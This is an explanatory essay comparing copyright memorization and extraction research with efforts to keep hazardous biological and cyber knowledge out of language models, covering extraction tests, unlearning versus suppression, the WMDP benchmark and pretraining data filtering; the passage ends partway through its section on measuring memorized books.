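# What copyright extraction research teaches about containing hazardous biological and cyber knowledge in language models

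## What the two fields are trying to prevent

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on vast amounts of text, including some that people would rather the models could not output. Two fields of research deal with this problem. One focuses on copyright. Its researchers measure how much of a particular book, song or news article a model has stored, and developers try to stop the model from reproducing it. The other deals with hazardous knowledge, meaning technical knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious biological or cyber harm. Although the people and motives differ, both fields have to start from how a model stores information.

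### How a model stores text

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To set them, a training program feeds the model a stretch of text, checks the probability the model assigned to the token that came next (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a dataset that can contain trillions of tokens.

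A model's weights stay fixed after training unless someone trains it further. Given any opening text, they define a probability for every possible next token. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon". To write a longer passage, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives essentially the same output every time. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the output varies from run to run, even though the weights are the same.

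Nobody can open a language model's weights and find a paragraph in them. An engineer can point to the ones and zeros that make up a file on a disk, but Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, stress that this is generally not possible with models, even for the companies that build them. Many of the difficulties in both fields stem from this. A developer can't simply delete what it can't locate, and a tester mostly has to infer from the model's output whether something has been removed.

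The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a picture compressed so much that it has lost its detail. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) accept the comparison but argue that the blur is uneven, with some parts of the picture still sharp and a few exact.

### Memorization, extraction and general learning

Researchers call those sharp patches memorization, meaning that a model's weights encode a specific piece of its training data. Training has made one sequence so likely that, at each step, the next word of the original is more probable than any alternative. The term is technical and does not imply that a model learns the way a student does.

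Extraction is getting a model to output memorized text, exactly or nearly so. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish extraction from memorization because the two happen at different times. Memorization happens during training, and the text then stays in the weights whether or not anyone later types the prompt that extracts it.

In the best-known case, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words. Skill at predicting English is not enough to reproduce three hundred pages of a particular book, so the text has to be in the weights in some form. Yet a similar procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. Lemley and Cooper report that the model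 continued the opening with plausible prose that did not match the book. It did name the hero, James Stark, who was not mentioned in the prompt, so it had retained something of the novel but not its sentences.

*FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models acquire knowledge, distinguishes verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces the exact wording, from factual memorization, where it reproduces the content in completely different words. Models can also generalize, which *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes as using underlying patterns in the training data to produce something new. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a computer-generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. Vader is recognizable, but no such picture existed in the training data. Copyright extraction research concentrates on wording. People trying to contain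 hazardous knowledge have to consider all three, because instructions work just as well when paraphrased, and a capable model may combine ordinary science into an answer that no single training document contained.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues say that the reasons a model memorizes one passage and not another are not fully understood. Text that occurs many times in the training data is more likely to be memorized. *Reason to Rote* (2025) lists model size and prompt length as factors alongside the number of duplicates, though prompt length presumably affects only how easily stored text comes out. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the repeats need not be exact, because models can piece a passage together from partly overlapping versions of it. The survey also reports that models memorize simpler, more predictable text more easily. Training a model not to memorize might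 make it worse, since some researchers think models need memorization to generalize well, especially to rare cases.

A successful extraction is good evidence that a model memorized a text, provided the text wasn't simply predictable, but a failed extraction proves little. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out. This is a smaller problem for copyright researchers, since a plaintiff needs only the successful extractions, than for a developer who claims that a model cannot supply dangerous help and relies on failed extractions as evidence.

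### Who works on copied text, and why

Computer scientists had studied memorization for years before authors, publishers and newspapers went to court. They treated it mostly as a privacy problem, because a model that repeats its training data might repeat someone's personal details. On December 27, 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that their models had memorized its articles and would continue them at length when given an opening passage. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, and that such use was neither typical nor allowed.

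By Lemley and Cooper's count, more than a hundred lawsuits alleging copyright infringement by generative AI were pending by the summer of 2026. Most challenge the training, and a growing number challenge the outputs. Two European rulings in November 2025 also considered whether the model itself is an infringing copy. A Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures at issue. American courts had not yet ruled on this question. It matters because copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could in principle include a model.

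In the consolidated case against OpenAI in New York, the argument in October 2026 was over fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rights holders, told the court that AI training does not serve a "transformative" purpose, which can make copying fair. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) took the opposite view in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, and also argued that the court should judge the matter by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. If judges accept that, how often a model reproduces a text will matter legally, and they will need memorization researchers to measure it.

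### Who works on hazardous knowledge, and why

A beginner following written instructions in an ordinary biology laboratory might find something growing in a dish where nothing should be, or get an instrument reading that makes no sense. The beginner can now send a photograph to a chatbot and get a sensible suggestion about what went wrong, which until recently took an experienced colleague.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models on questions of roughly this kind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that models first gave better answers than human experts in mid-2025. These answers are useful to almost everyone who asks, but the worry is that they could also help the rare person with a harmful project who previously lacked the hands-on skill to carry it out. Software security raises the same concern, because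 the ability to find a flaw in a program helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to break in. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could finish on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and reports that newer models then exceeded that trend.

Unlike *Harry Potter*, the help the beginner receives has no author or fixed wording, and it may draw on many harmless textbooks and forum posts.

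AI developers, specialists in biosecurity and computer security, and government institutes such as AISI work on containing hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, brought academic institutions, consultants and companies together to build WMDP, the set of test questions that much of the field now uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than a hundred experts, includes biological, chemical and cyber attacks among the risks of general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) cites a recent international expert consensus that frontier systems are lowering the expertise required for biological misuse. People in this field have to meet a much stricter standard than a publisher does, because a single attack might be enough to cause the harm they want to prevent.

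### Closed models, open weights and fine-tuning

How much protection a developer can offer depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can add filters that check prompts and outputs, so the product may never return a page of a novel even if the weights encode the whole book.

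Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Whoever runs the model can leave the filters off. AISI notes that if someone later discovers a weakness, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. AISI estimated that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones at the end of 2025.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on data chosen for a purpose. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into a chatbot, and to train the chatbot to decline certain requests. It works by changing the weights, so anyone who has the weights can do it too, including to undo the developer's fine-tuning.

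Both fields care about open release, but for different reasons. If the law treats a model as containing a copy of a book, downloading the model makes another copy, even if nobody prompts it. Biosecurity experts worry about what a determined person can get out of the model after downloading it, with unlimited time and the freedom to retrain it, but they consider the download itself harmless.

### Removal, suppression and a shared word

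A developer can remove unwanted material or suppress it. Removal means making a model whose weights were never influenced by the targeted data, which normally requires training a new model without it. Suppression means making the targeted output less likely, though the underlying information may remain in the weights. A developer can do this by training or editing the existing model, or by filtering its output.

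The distinction between removal and suppression comes from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues in computer science and law. The paper notes that removal applies to discrete items that someone can find in the dataset, such as one scientific paper or one picture, and can't target a pattern the model has learned from many documents. Removal is also often prohibitively expensive for large models. Suppression costs less and can target such patterns, but it doesn't guarantee that the unwanted output will never appear.

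Researchers in both fields call their work "unlearning". The word became popular because of European privacy law, which since 2018 has given people a right to have their personal data erased. Scrapping an entire model to satisfy one person's request would be unreasonable, so researchers looked for ways to remove only that person's influence. With generative models, researchers began using the term for attempts to control outputs as well. It now usually means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge, and most current methods do this by suppressing that data or knowledge.

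*The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, announced a question set and said that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether", unlike safeguards that only suppress it. The method it presented altered an existing model. Low test scores do not show that the knowledge has left the weights, even when attempts to get around the safeguard also fail.

The two fields share tools and methods as well as vocabulary. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software toolkit, covers the removal of books and news articles as well as hazardous knowledge, and *K-Bench* (2026) provides thirteen unlearning algorithms for tests of both kinds of removal. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) applies a single method to private data, copyrighted content and hazardous knowledge.

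The two jobs differ even when they share an algorithm. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) also tests one method on both sides. On the copyright side, the target includes 889 BBC news articles that the model had received through fine-tuning, so the researchers know exactly what was added. On the hazardous side, nobody had fine-tuned the model on the material to be forgotten, so whatever it could answer about biology or computer security came from its general training. Success at removing a recent, known addition is fairly weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from general training.

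Which methods and findings from copyright extraction carry over to keeping hazardous biological and cyber knowledge out of reach, and which depend on having a fixed text to look for? The question arises at several stages of a developer's work. First, someone has to decide what must not be recoverable, and then find a way to measure whether a model holds it. Extraction tests are used for text, and mostly question sets for hazardous knowledge. The developer can keep the material out of the training data, or try to remove or suppress it afterwards. Either way, someone has to test whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, including after further changes to the weights, before the developer decides whether to serve the model behind filters or release it for anyone to download.

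## Deciding what must not be recoverable

A publisher who wants a novel kept out of a chatbot's answers can send the developer a copy. A biosecurity expert can only describe the kind of help a model should not give, because that help could take thousands of forms and a complete list of them would itself be dangerous.

### Wording and facts

Copyright protects an author's expression and leaves the underlying facts and ideas free for anyone to use. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) quotes the US Copyright Act, which denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". That list also fairly describes what people working to contain hazardous knowledge want to keep out of reach, because a dangerous text is dangerous for the procedure in it, whatever the author's style.

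Suppose a cookbook contains the sentence "In a freezing kitchen, dough rises about as fast as a cathedral." Another writer might write "Bread dough rises very slowly in a cold room." Both state the same fact, and a baker who reads either one knows to wait longer or find a warmer shelf. The table shows what researchers in each field would want from a model if baking were hazardous.

| What the model outputs | Copyright takedown | Hazard containment |
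|---|---|---|
| The cookbook's sentence, word for word | Block | Block |
| The paraphrase | Allow | Block |
| The bare fact, in answer to a question | Allow | Block |
| The cookbook's sentence with "freezing" changed to "sweltering" | Block | Allow |

Changing one word makes the advice false but leaves nearly all the author's wording in place. That would do little for a copyright owner, though it could make a dangerous instruction useless. (A real copyright dispute would be about pages and chapters, since a single sentence is rarely worth a lawsuit.)

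*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark around this distinction. It uses "takedown" for any measure that stops a model from reproducing listed content after a copyright owner's request. In the paper's example, a model should not recite a news article, but if the article mentions that Barack Obama was the 44th president, the model should remain free to say so. To test each method, the researchers give the model the opening of a passage and measure how closely its continuation matches the original, with lower scores being better. They also ask it questions about facts in the same news articles, with higher scores being better.

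WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge question set from the Center for AI Safety, also consists of questions about facts, but there the aim is a low score. Wei and colleagues found that unlearning reduced copying but also damaged the model's knowledge of the facts, which they recorded as a fault. Someone trying to contain hazardous knowledge would have wanted that damage, provided the facts lost were the hazardous ones.

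The two fields also specify their targets differently. A copyright owner can supply the exact text to block, and a computer can check whether an output matches it. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for instance, has an optional filter that compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with public code. A hazardous subject can't be checked this way because nobody can list everything that belongs to it. The Center for AI Safety notes that, in contrast to work on copyright and privacy, it did not give its unlearning method the test questions. The method had to generalize to the whole subject from samples of related text.

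Secrecy makes it harder to specify which hazardous knowledge must not be recoverable. An author can safely tell a developer which book to block, but the Center for AI Safety had to keep the most sensitive material out of its own benchmark. Its questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. A developer who uses the benchmark to decide what to remove is therefore working from a proxy for the most dangerous knowledge.

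### Memorization is the wrong target for both fields

The table simplifies copyright in one respect, because some works are protected beyond their wording. Haviv and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, describe a range from thin to thick protection. A news article that mostly conveys facts gets thin protection, which covers only exact or nearly exact copying. A novel gets thick protection, so even a thorough rewording may infringe if it keeps the characters, their relationships and the structure of the story.

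Thick protection, which applies to fiction, is the part of copyright most like the problem of hazardous knowledge, since in both cases a tester has to recognize the same content in unfamiliar words. Scientific papers, laboratory manuals and technical documentation are mostly factual or functional, so they would presumably get thin protection, which covers almost entirely their wording. Hazardous knowledge is most likely to appear in these texts, and biosecurity experts care less about their wording than about anything else in them.

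Haviv and colleagues argue mainly that researchers should stop treating memorization as a stand-in for copyright infringement and should instead judge a model by its outputs. Memorization is not sufficient for infringement, since a model may memorize a phone number or a common idiom that nobody owns. Nor is it necessary, since a model may infringe without having memorized any particular work. As an example, they show generated pictures of the video-game character Super Mario that, to their knowledge, were not in the training data. The character remains recognizable across changes of pose, style and scene.

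The argument is at least as strong for hazardous knowledge, because memorizing a safety notice doesn't make a model dangerous, and a model can explain a dangerous procedure without having memorized any sentence about it. Haviv and colleagues suggest asking whether an output's similarity to a work persists across different prompts, and a tester of hazardous knowledge would want to know the same about a dangerous answer. They also suggest asking whether the model would have produced something similar without access to the original work. This matters in copyright, where independent creation is a defence, but much less for hazardous knowledge, because working instructions are equally dangerous whether the model learned them from one paper or worked them out from twenty.

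The effort needed to extract material from a model may matter in copyright law, but it shouldn't reassure a developer worried about misuse. Haviv and colleagues point out that a PDF counts as a copy of a book because ordinary software opens it, while an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key arguably doesn't. They compare extraction tests to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes prior knowledge, invasive techniques and persistence. In their view, a successful extraction doesn't prove that the model contains a copy in the legal sense, because the extractor contributed so much. Cooper and Grimmelmann disagree, and hold that a model which has memorized a work is a copy of it. Whoever is right about the law, the developer is worried about knowledgeable people making a deliberate effort, and a deleted file that such people can recover is still available to them.

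### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues, who distinguished removal from suppression, list five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what it can do. They presented a version of this argument at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Several of their examples come from copyright, and most of those problems become harder when the target is hazardous knowledge.

If a law required a developer to remove a work from a model, suppressing it, which only makes it unlikely to appear in outputs, would not be enough. If the complaint is only about outputs, suppression may be enough, and Bogen and colleagues expect courts to ask whether the developer made a reasonable effort. For hazardous knowledge, whether suppression is enough depends less on legal wording than on whether someone can reverse it. A copyright owner may accept a model that reproduces a page only under elaborate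 and unusual prompting, but a developer should expect people seeking a dangerous procedure to try such prompting.

**Removing data does not guarantee safe outputs.** Researchers often call retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues test this idea on CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model could still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse on request because it had learned from people's own photographs, including some of the kind that visitors take at Disney World.

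In principle, someone could search the collection again and remove the holiday photographs too. Hazardous knowledge can be harder to remove, because there may be no single dangerous item to find. Many potential hazards come from combining material that is innocent or has important legitimate uses. Bogen and colleagues observe that someone who put together everything taught in high-school chemistry could work out the formulas of toxic molecules. No single lesson contains the dangerous part, and removing the whole subject would leave a model useless for chemistry. Bogen and colleagues do accept that some items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough in themselves to remove.

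A model's output depends on what the user provides as well as on the training data. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model trained without any data about one particular person. When a user supplies that person's address and age, the model makes a good guess at the person's state of health, based on what it learned from data about many similar people. Similarly, a user can paste in a scientific paper that the developer excluded from training and ask for an explanation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained without certain biology texts still answered questions about them well when given a passage containing the answer. Deciding what knowledge a model should not contain is therefore separate from deciding what it should not help with, and developers can't carry out the second decision by editing the training data.

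**A harmless output can have a harmful use.** A user may already have a recipe for a toxic substance and ask only about a step that is hard to follow. The model's reply could be a correct and ordinary explanation of one chemical reaction. Copyright has a milder version of this problem, since the same picture of Mickey Mouse may be lawful in a parody but unlawful on a lunchbox. A court can consider how the picture was used, but a developer has to decide what to remove in advance, without knowing who will ask or what else they know. Bogen and colleagues conclude that no method applied to the model can control how its outputs are used, and it is hard to see how one could.

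**Targeting has side effects.** To stop a model drawing Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to make it worse at drawing other cartoon mice that nobody owns. The Center for AI Safety saw a similar effect in biology when it applied its unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The model's score on college biology questions fell only from 68% to 63%, but its score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52% to 26%, about the level of random guessing. The virology questions came from a general exam for language models and were not part of the target. The losses were greatest in the knowledge closest to the target, where doctors, students and vaccine researchers are the people most likely to notice.

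For these reasons, Bogen and colleagues distrust any promise of a model that can do "everything but X". They compare such a model to a personal computer that can do everything except commit fraud, which nobody has managed to build. Their example of a machine that can't design a bioweapon is a toaster, which can do little besides make toast.

### The case that the boundary is good enough

The Center for AI Safety accepts that there is no sharp line between hazardous knowledge and ordinary science, but proposes dividing knowledge into three levels. In biology, the harmless level contains textbook facts about cells, and the most dangerous level contains information such as complete instructions for a weapon. Between them is expert knowledge, such as specialized virology. The benchmark tests this middle level, and the unlearning method is meant to remove it. The Center reasons that a person needs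 the expert knowledge to reach the most dangerous level, so removing it should prevent them from getting there while leaving the textbook facts intact.

The Center checked part of this with 122 biology questions it had withheld from publication because they were too sensitive. Both before and after unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored similarly on the withheld questions and the public ones. This is useful evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, but it doesn't show that either set covers the subject, because the same group of experts wrote both with the same threats in mind.

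The Center had to make judgments that no measurement could settle when it set the levels. It mostly left defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, out of the material to be removed, because a model without it would be less useful to people trying to prevent harm. It included research on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. It acknowledged that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but thought the general public would gain little from wide access. A hospital researcher might well have decided otherwise. In chemistry, the Center wrote questions to measure hazardous knowledge but didn't try to make models unlearn it, because it was unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to their general abilities.

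A boundary might work better than the five mismatches suggest. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the relevant scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from only a small subset of training documents. A specialized laboratory technique appears in far fewer places on the internet than rudeness does. If they are right, a developer could remove most of the relevant knowledge without understanding exactly how the model would have used it.

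The success of O'Brien and colleagues' own filter, described in the section on training data, partly supports the idea. The stronger version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, because its designers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. That share is small, but it is far more than the few documents anyone would call dangerous, so the experiment shows that a loose boundary can work and leaves open whether a tight one would. O'Brien and colleagues also say that they did not address where acceptable knowledge ends, and took the existing WMDP questions as their target.

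Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to write the boundary down in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They compared several programs for spotting harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model working from a written definition of harm did best on artificial test documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filtering. A smaller program trained on labelled examples worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, or that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

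They nevertheless conclude that developers can separate harmful data from harmless data effectively. The evidence that the separation is effective is modest, since at the setting they chose the model kept about two-thirds of its above-chance score on the hazardous questions. The evidence that filtering need not do much damage is stronger, because they saw no significant drop on any of the ordinary tests. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology, as we would expect from the argument about side effects.

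A document may also be the wrong unit for the boundary. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short quotations scattered through them. Removing French documents would have missed those quotations, and removing every document with a French phrase would have discarded a lot of English. Hazardous knowledge could enter in the same way, through a paragraph in a review article or a reply on a forum, which would weaken the claim that it comes from a small set of documents.

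Rathi and Radford respond by marking individual tokens within documents for exclusion. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. Marking tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and it did less damage to ability in biology. Two subjects that share most of their vocabulary and much of their theory can therefore be partly separated, which is encouraging for efforts to separate vaccine research from its misuse. But medicine is a large subject with its own journals, exams and professional language, and it is much easier to distinguish from biology than a dangerous experiment is from a legitimate one that uses the same equipment.

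The boundary is clearest where existing labels already mark it. Biological databases label entries by species, so developers of models that work with genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text have been able to exclude data by organism. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Excluding data by species is about as close as the field gets to working from a publisher's list of titles. Web pages have no such labels, and a discussion of laboratory technique may apply to a dozen organisms without naming any of them.

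Although filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance*, co-lead author O'Brien has written on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve. A stronger model may be able to describe a technique it has never read about if it knows the surrounding science. The developer would then have to widen the boundary of what to filter with each new model, removing more and more of ordinary biology.

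### Biological knowledge and cyber skill

All these attempts at a boundary assume that what must be contained is knowledge stored in a model. The material the Center for AI Safety used for unlearning shows that this assumption fits biology better than computer security. For biology, the Center used the scientific papers from which its experts had written the questions. Computer security had no equivalent literature, so the Center searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for passages containing certain keywords, and then used another language model to rate how much practical detail about attacks each passage contained.

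The questions differ too. The biology questions mostly test knowledge, including some of the practical kind that helps a person troubleshoot an experiment. About 44% of the 1,987 cyber questions are in categories that involve reading and interpreting assembly code (the low-level instructions that a processor runs), program functions or packets of network data. A model can't rely on memory alone to answer these, because the particular code may never have appeared in its training data. GPT-4, the strongest model the Center tested, scored 82% on the biology questions and 55% on the cyber ones. This gap is consistent with the cyber questions requiring more than recall, though they may simply have been harder.

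A programmer who repairs software needs the same ability as an attacker to read unfamiliar code and notice what is wrong with it. Developers work hard to train models to do this well, and customers pay for it, so removing the ability would mean giving up one of the main reasons for having the model. This problem is harder than the high-school chemistry example, where the innocent knowledge and the dangerous result are at least different things. In software, defenders and attackers do the same thing to find a flaw and differ only in how they use it afterward.

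Some experiments, however, have reduced a model's knowledge of a sensitive subject with little loss of broader knowledge. When the Center applied its method to Zephyr-7B, the model's score on computer security questions dropped from 65% to 45%, but its score on college computer science barely moved, from 50% to 49%. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports a more thorough attempt, carried out with the research company AE Studio. The model had a separate group of extra neurons for each of several sensitive subjects, and only the cybersecurity group could learn from cybersecurity text during training. Deleting that group afterwards removed the capability about as well as never training on the text, with no loss of general performance. The same procedure worked for virology.

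Both results suggest that cyber ability is at least partly separable from general computing knowledge, but both measured fairly bookish knowledge. The Center used multiple-choice questions, and Anthropic measured how well the model predicted the next token of a text. A model that has lost the vocabulary of computer security will predict security articles badly, but it might still be able to find a mistake in a program. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test real tasks, and warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

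Government evaluators already measure cyber ability by giving models tasks to complete rather than facts to recall. Using such tasks, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish alone was doubling every few months. Improvement that fast is easier to explain by better coding, planning and persistence than by more training on text about hacking, but the trend doesn't show which caused it. Training a strong coding model without security text and then giving it tasks like AISI's could separate these causes. Neither Anthropic nor the Center for AI Safety did this, so it remains uncertain how much of a capable model's cyber skill would survive such filtering.

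A list of things to remove would still have some use in computer security. It could cover how particular attack tools work, which is the subject of many of the questions on breaking into a system and on what an intruder does once inside. Those two categories make up 23% of the cyber questions. Like a laboratory technique, this knowledge is specific and appears in identifiable documents. Removing it might hold back a beginner using a weak model, but it would be less effective with a model that can read a tool's documentation as needed or write its own tool.

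The Center for AI Safety recognizes that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, and proposes giving approved professionals the full model and everyone else a restricted one. The same arrangement would suit virologists, and the restricted model could still be a good general assistant because few people need specialized virology in their daily work. But a cyber restriction that weakened the underlying programming skill would make the model worse for ordinary programmers, so a developer is likely to leave the skill in place and try to control who uses it and for what.

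## Measuring memorized text

A copyright researcher can test whether a model has memorized a novel by checking the model against the text, passage by passage. The researcher can also calculate how likely the model is to produce a given passage and how many attempts extracting it would take. Only some of these measurements will help people who want to contain hazardous knowledge, because that knowledge has no fixed text.

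### A single attempt

The standard test for memorization uses a passage of training text, usually 100 tokens long. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix), lets it continue, and compares its output with the next 50 tokens of the original (the suffix). If the two match exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and developers often report the results when they release a model.

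*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) ran the test on random passages from the Pile, a large public training dataset. It always looked for the last 50 tokens but varied the length of the prompt before them. Larger models reproduced more. For comparison, the paper tested GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, and found it nearly twice as accurate with a 950-token prompt as with a 50-token one. A long prompt makes the next words easier to guess, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the model remembers more.

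The test can also miss memorized text, because a model sometimes outputs a different memorized passage from the one the tester expected. For passages that occurred 100 times in the dataset, 15.8% of the model's continuations matched the expected text, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the dataset.

The usual test uses greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, so each prompt needs only one attempt. But many commercial models pick tokens at random, so users who repeat a prompt may get memorized text that the first attempt didn't produce.

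In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an open-weight model, the start of a passage from its training data. The model's top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens of the rest of the passage, but the correct 37th token was only its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore took a different token and never got back to the original, so the standard test records the passage as not extracted. Given the correct 37th token, the model's top choice was correct for every token that followed. When the software picks tokens at random instead, the model reproduces the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

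### The probability of a passage

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with the passage's generation probability, the chance that the model produces it in one attempt from a given prompt. They calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token when all the earlier tokens are correct. For a three-token suffix with token probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the generation probability would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%.

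These products shrink quickly as passages get longer. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of generating the whole passage is about 0.5% for 50 tokens and less than 0.003% for 100. Even a generation probability of 0.1% for a 50-token passage means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 87% at a typical step. Most sentences could continue in many ways, so a model rarely gives the correct token such a high probability unless it has memorized the text.

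The tester can get this number without generating any text, by feeding the model the complete passage once and reading off the probability it gave to each actual next token. This takes no more compute than the greedy test. Anyone who has the weights can do it, but people who test commercial chatbots usually have only the outputs, a case covered in the section on serving and releasing models.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails in the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, and enough random attempts extracted 9.04%. The greedy test also ranked some models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but repeated random attempts extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts they tried.

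Greedy results can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. For Pythia 2.8B, a user needs more than 17 attempts at each passage before the share of passages they have at least an even chance of getting matches the greedy rate.

### From probability to number of attempts

If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, it fails to produce it with probability 1 − p. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

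1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of generating a passage on each attempt has a 63% chance of generating it at least once in 100 attempts. The chance is below 100% because some runs of 100 produce the passage two or three times and others never produce it. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 attempts.

We can also turn the formula round to find how many attempts are needed for a chosen chance of success, c:

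n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

If a model has a small probability p of generating a passage in one attempt, a 95% chance of generating it at least once takes roughly 3/p attempts. That is about 3,000 attempts when p is one in a thousand, and about three million when p is one in a million.

The formula assumes that every attempt uses the same prompt and is independent of the others. Hayes and colleagues tested the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched its predictions. The formula also doesn't require a model to write from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in the tokens of a text over a series of steps, by multiplying together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each measured at the step where the model fills that token in.

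The attempts can come from many different people. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues imagine a million users who each enter the same prefix once. If the model generates the memorized suffix with a probability of 0.1%, about a thousand of them will see it, though hardly any were trying to extract it.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't set an acceptable probability of extraction, since leaking a stock phrase matters less than leaking somebody's personal details. They suggest that a developer could estimate how many queries an adversary can make and ensure that extraction takes more than that, if necessary by limiting how often people can use the model. This approach applies readily to hazardous knowledge, because a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts is weak against someone who can make ten thousand. But a developer can limit attempts only on its own servers,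 and someone who has downloaded the weights can make as many as their hardware allows.

### Testing a whole book

The Enron figures are averages over thousands of unrelated passages. A court deciding a copyright claim needs to know about one particular work, so Cooper and colleagues tested books individually. They took 100 tokens from the start of a book, calculated the probability that the model would generate the last 50 (the suffix) given the first 50, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the test. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 of these overlapping tests. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, and measured how much of the book lay inside at least one extracted suffix, which they call coverage.

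The latest version of the study covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models, in more than 3,000 experiments. The books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing and was used for training by several developers, including Meta for its Llama models. Cooper and colleagues picked half of the 200 at random. The rest included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta, so the 200 books aren't a representative sample of Books3, and the researchers don't present them as one.

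Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, coverage of most books was below 2%. But besides *Harry Potter*, it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table gives coverage for three models trained on Books3, counting only passages whose generation probability reaches the level shown.

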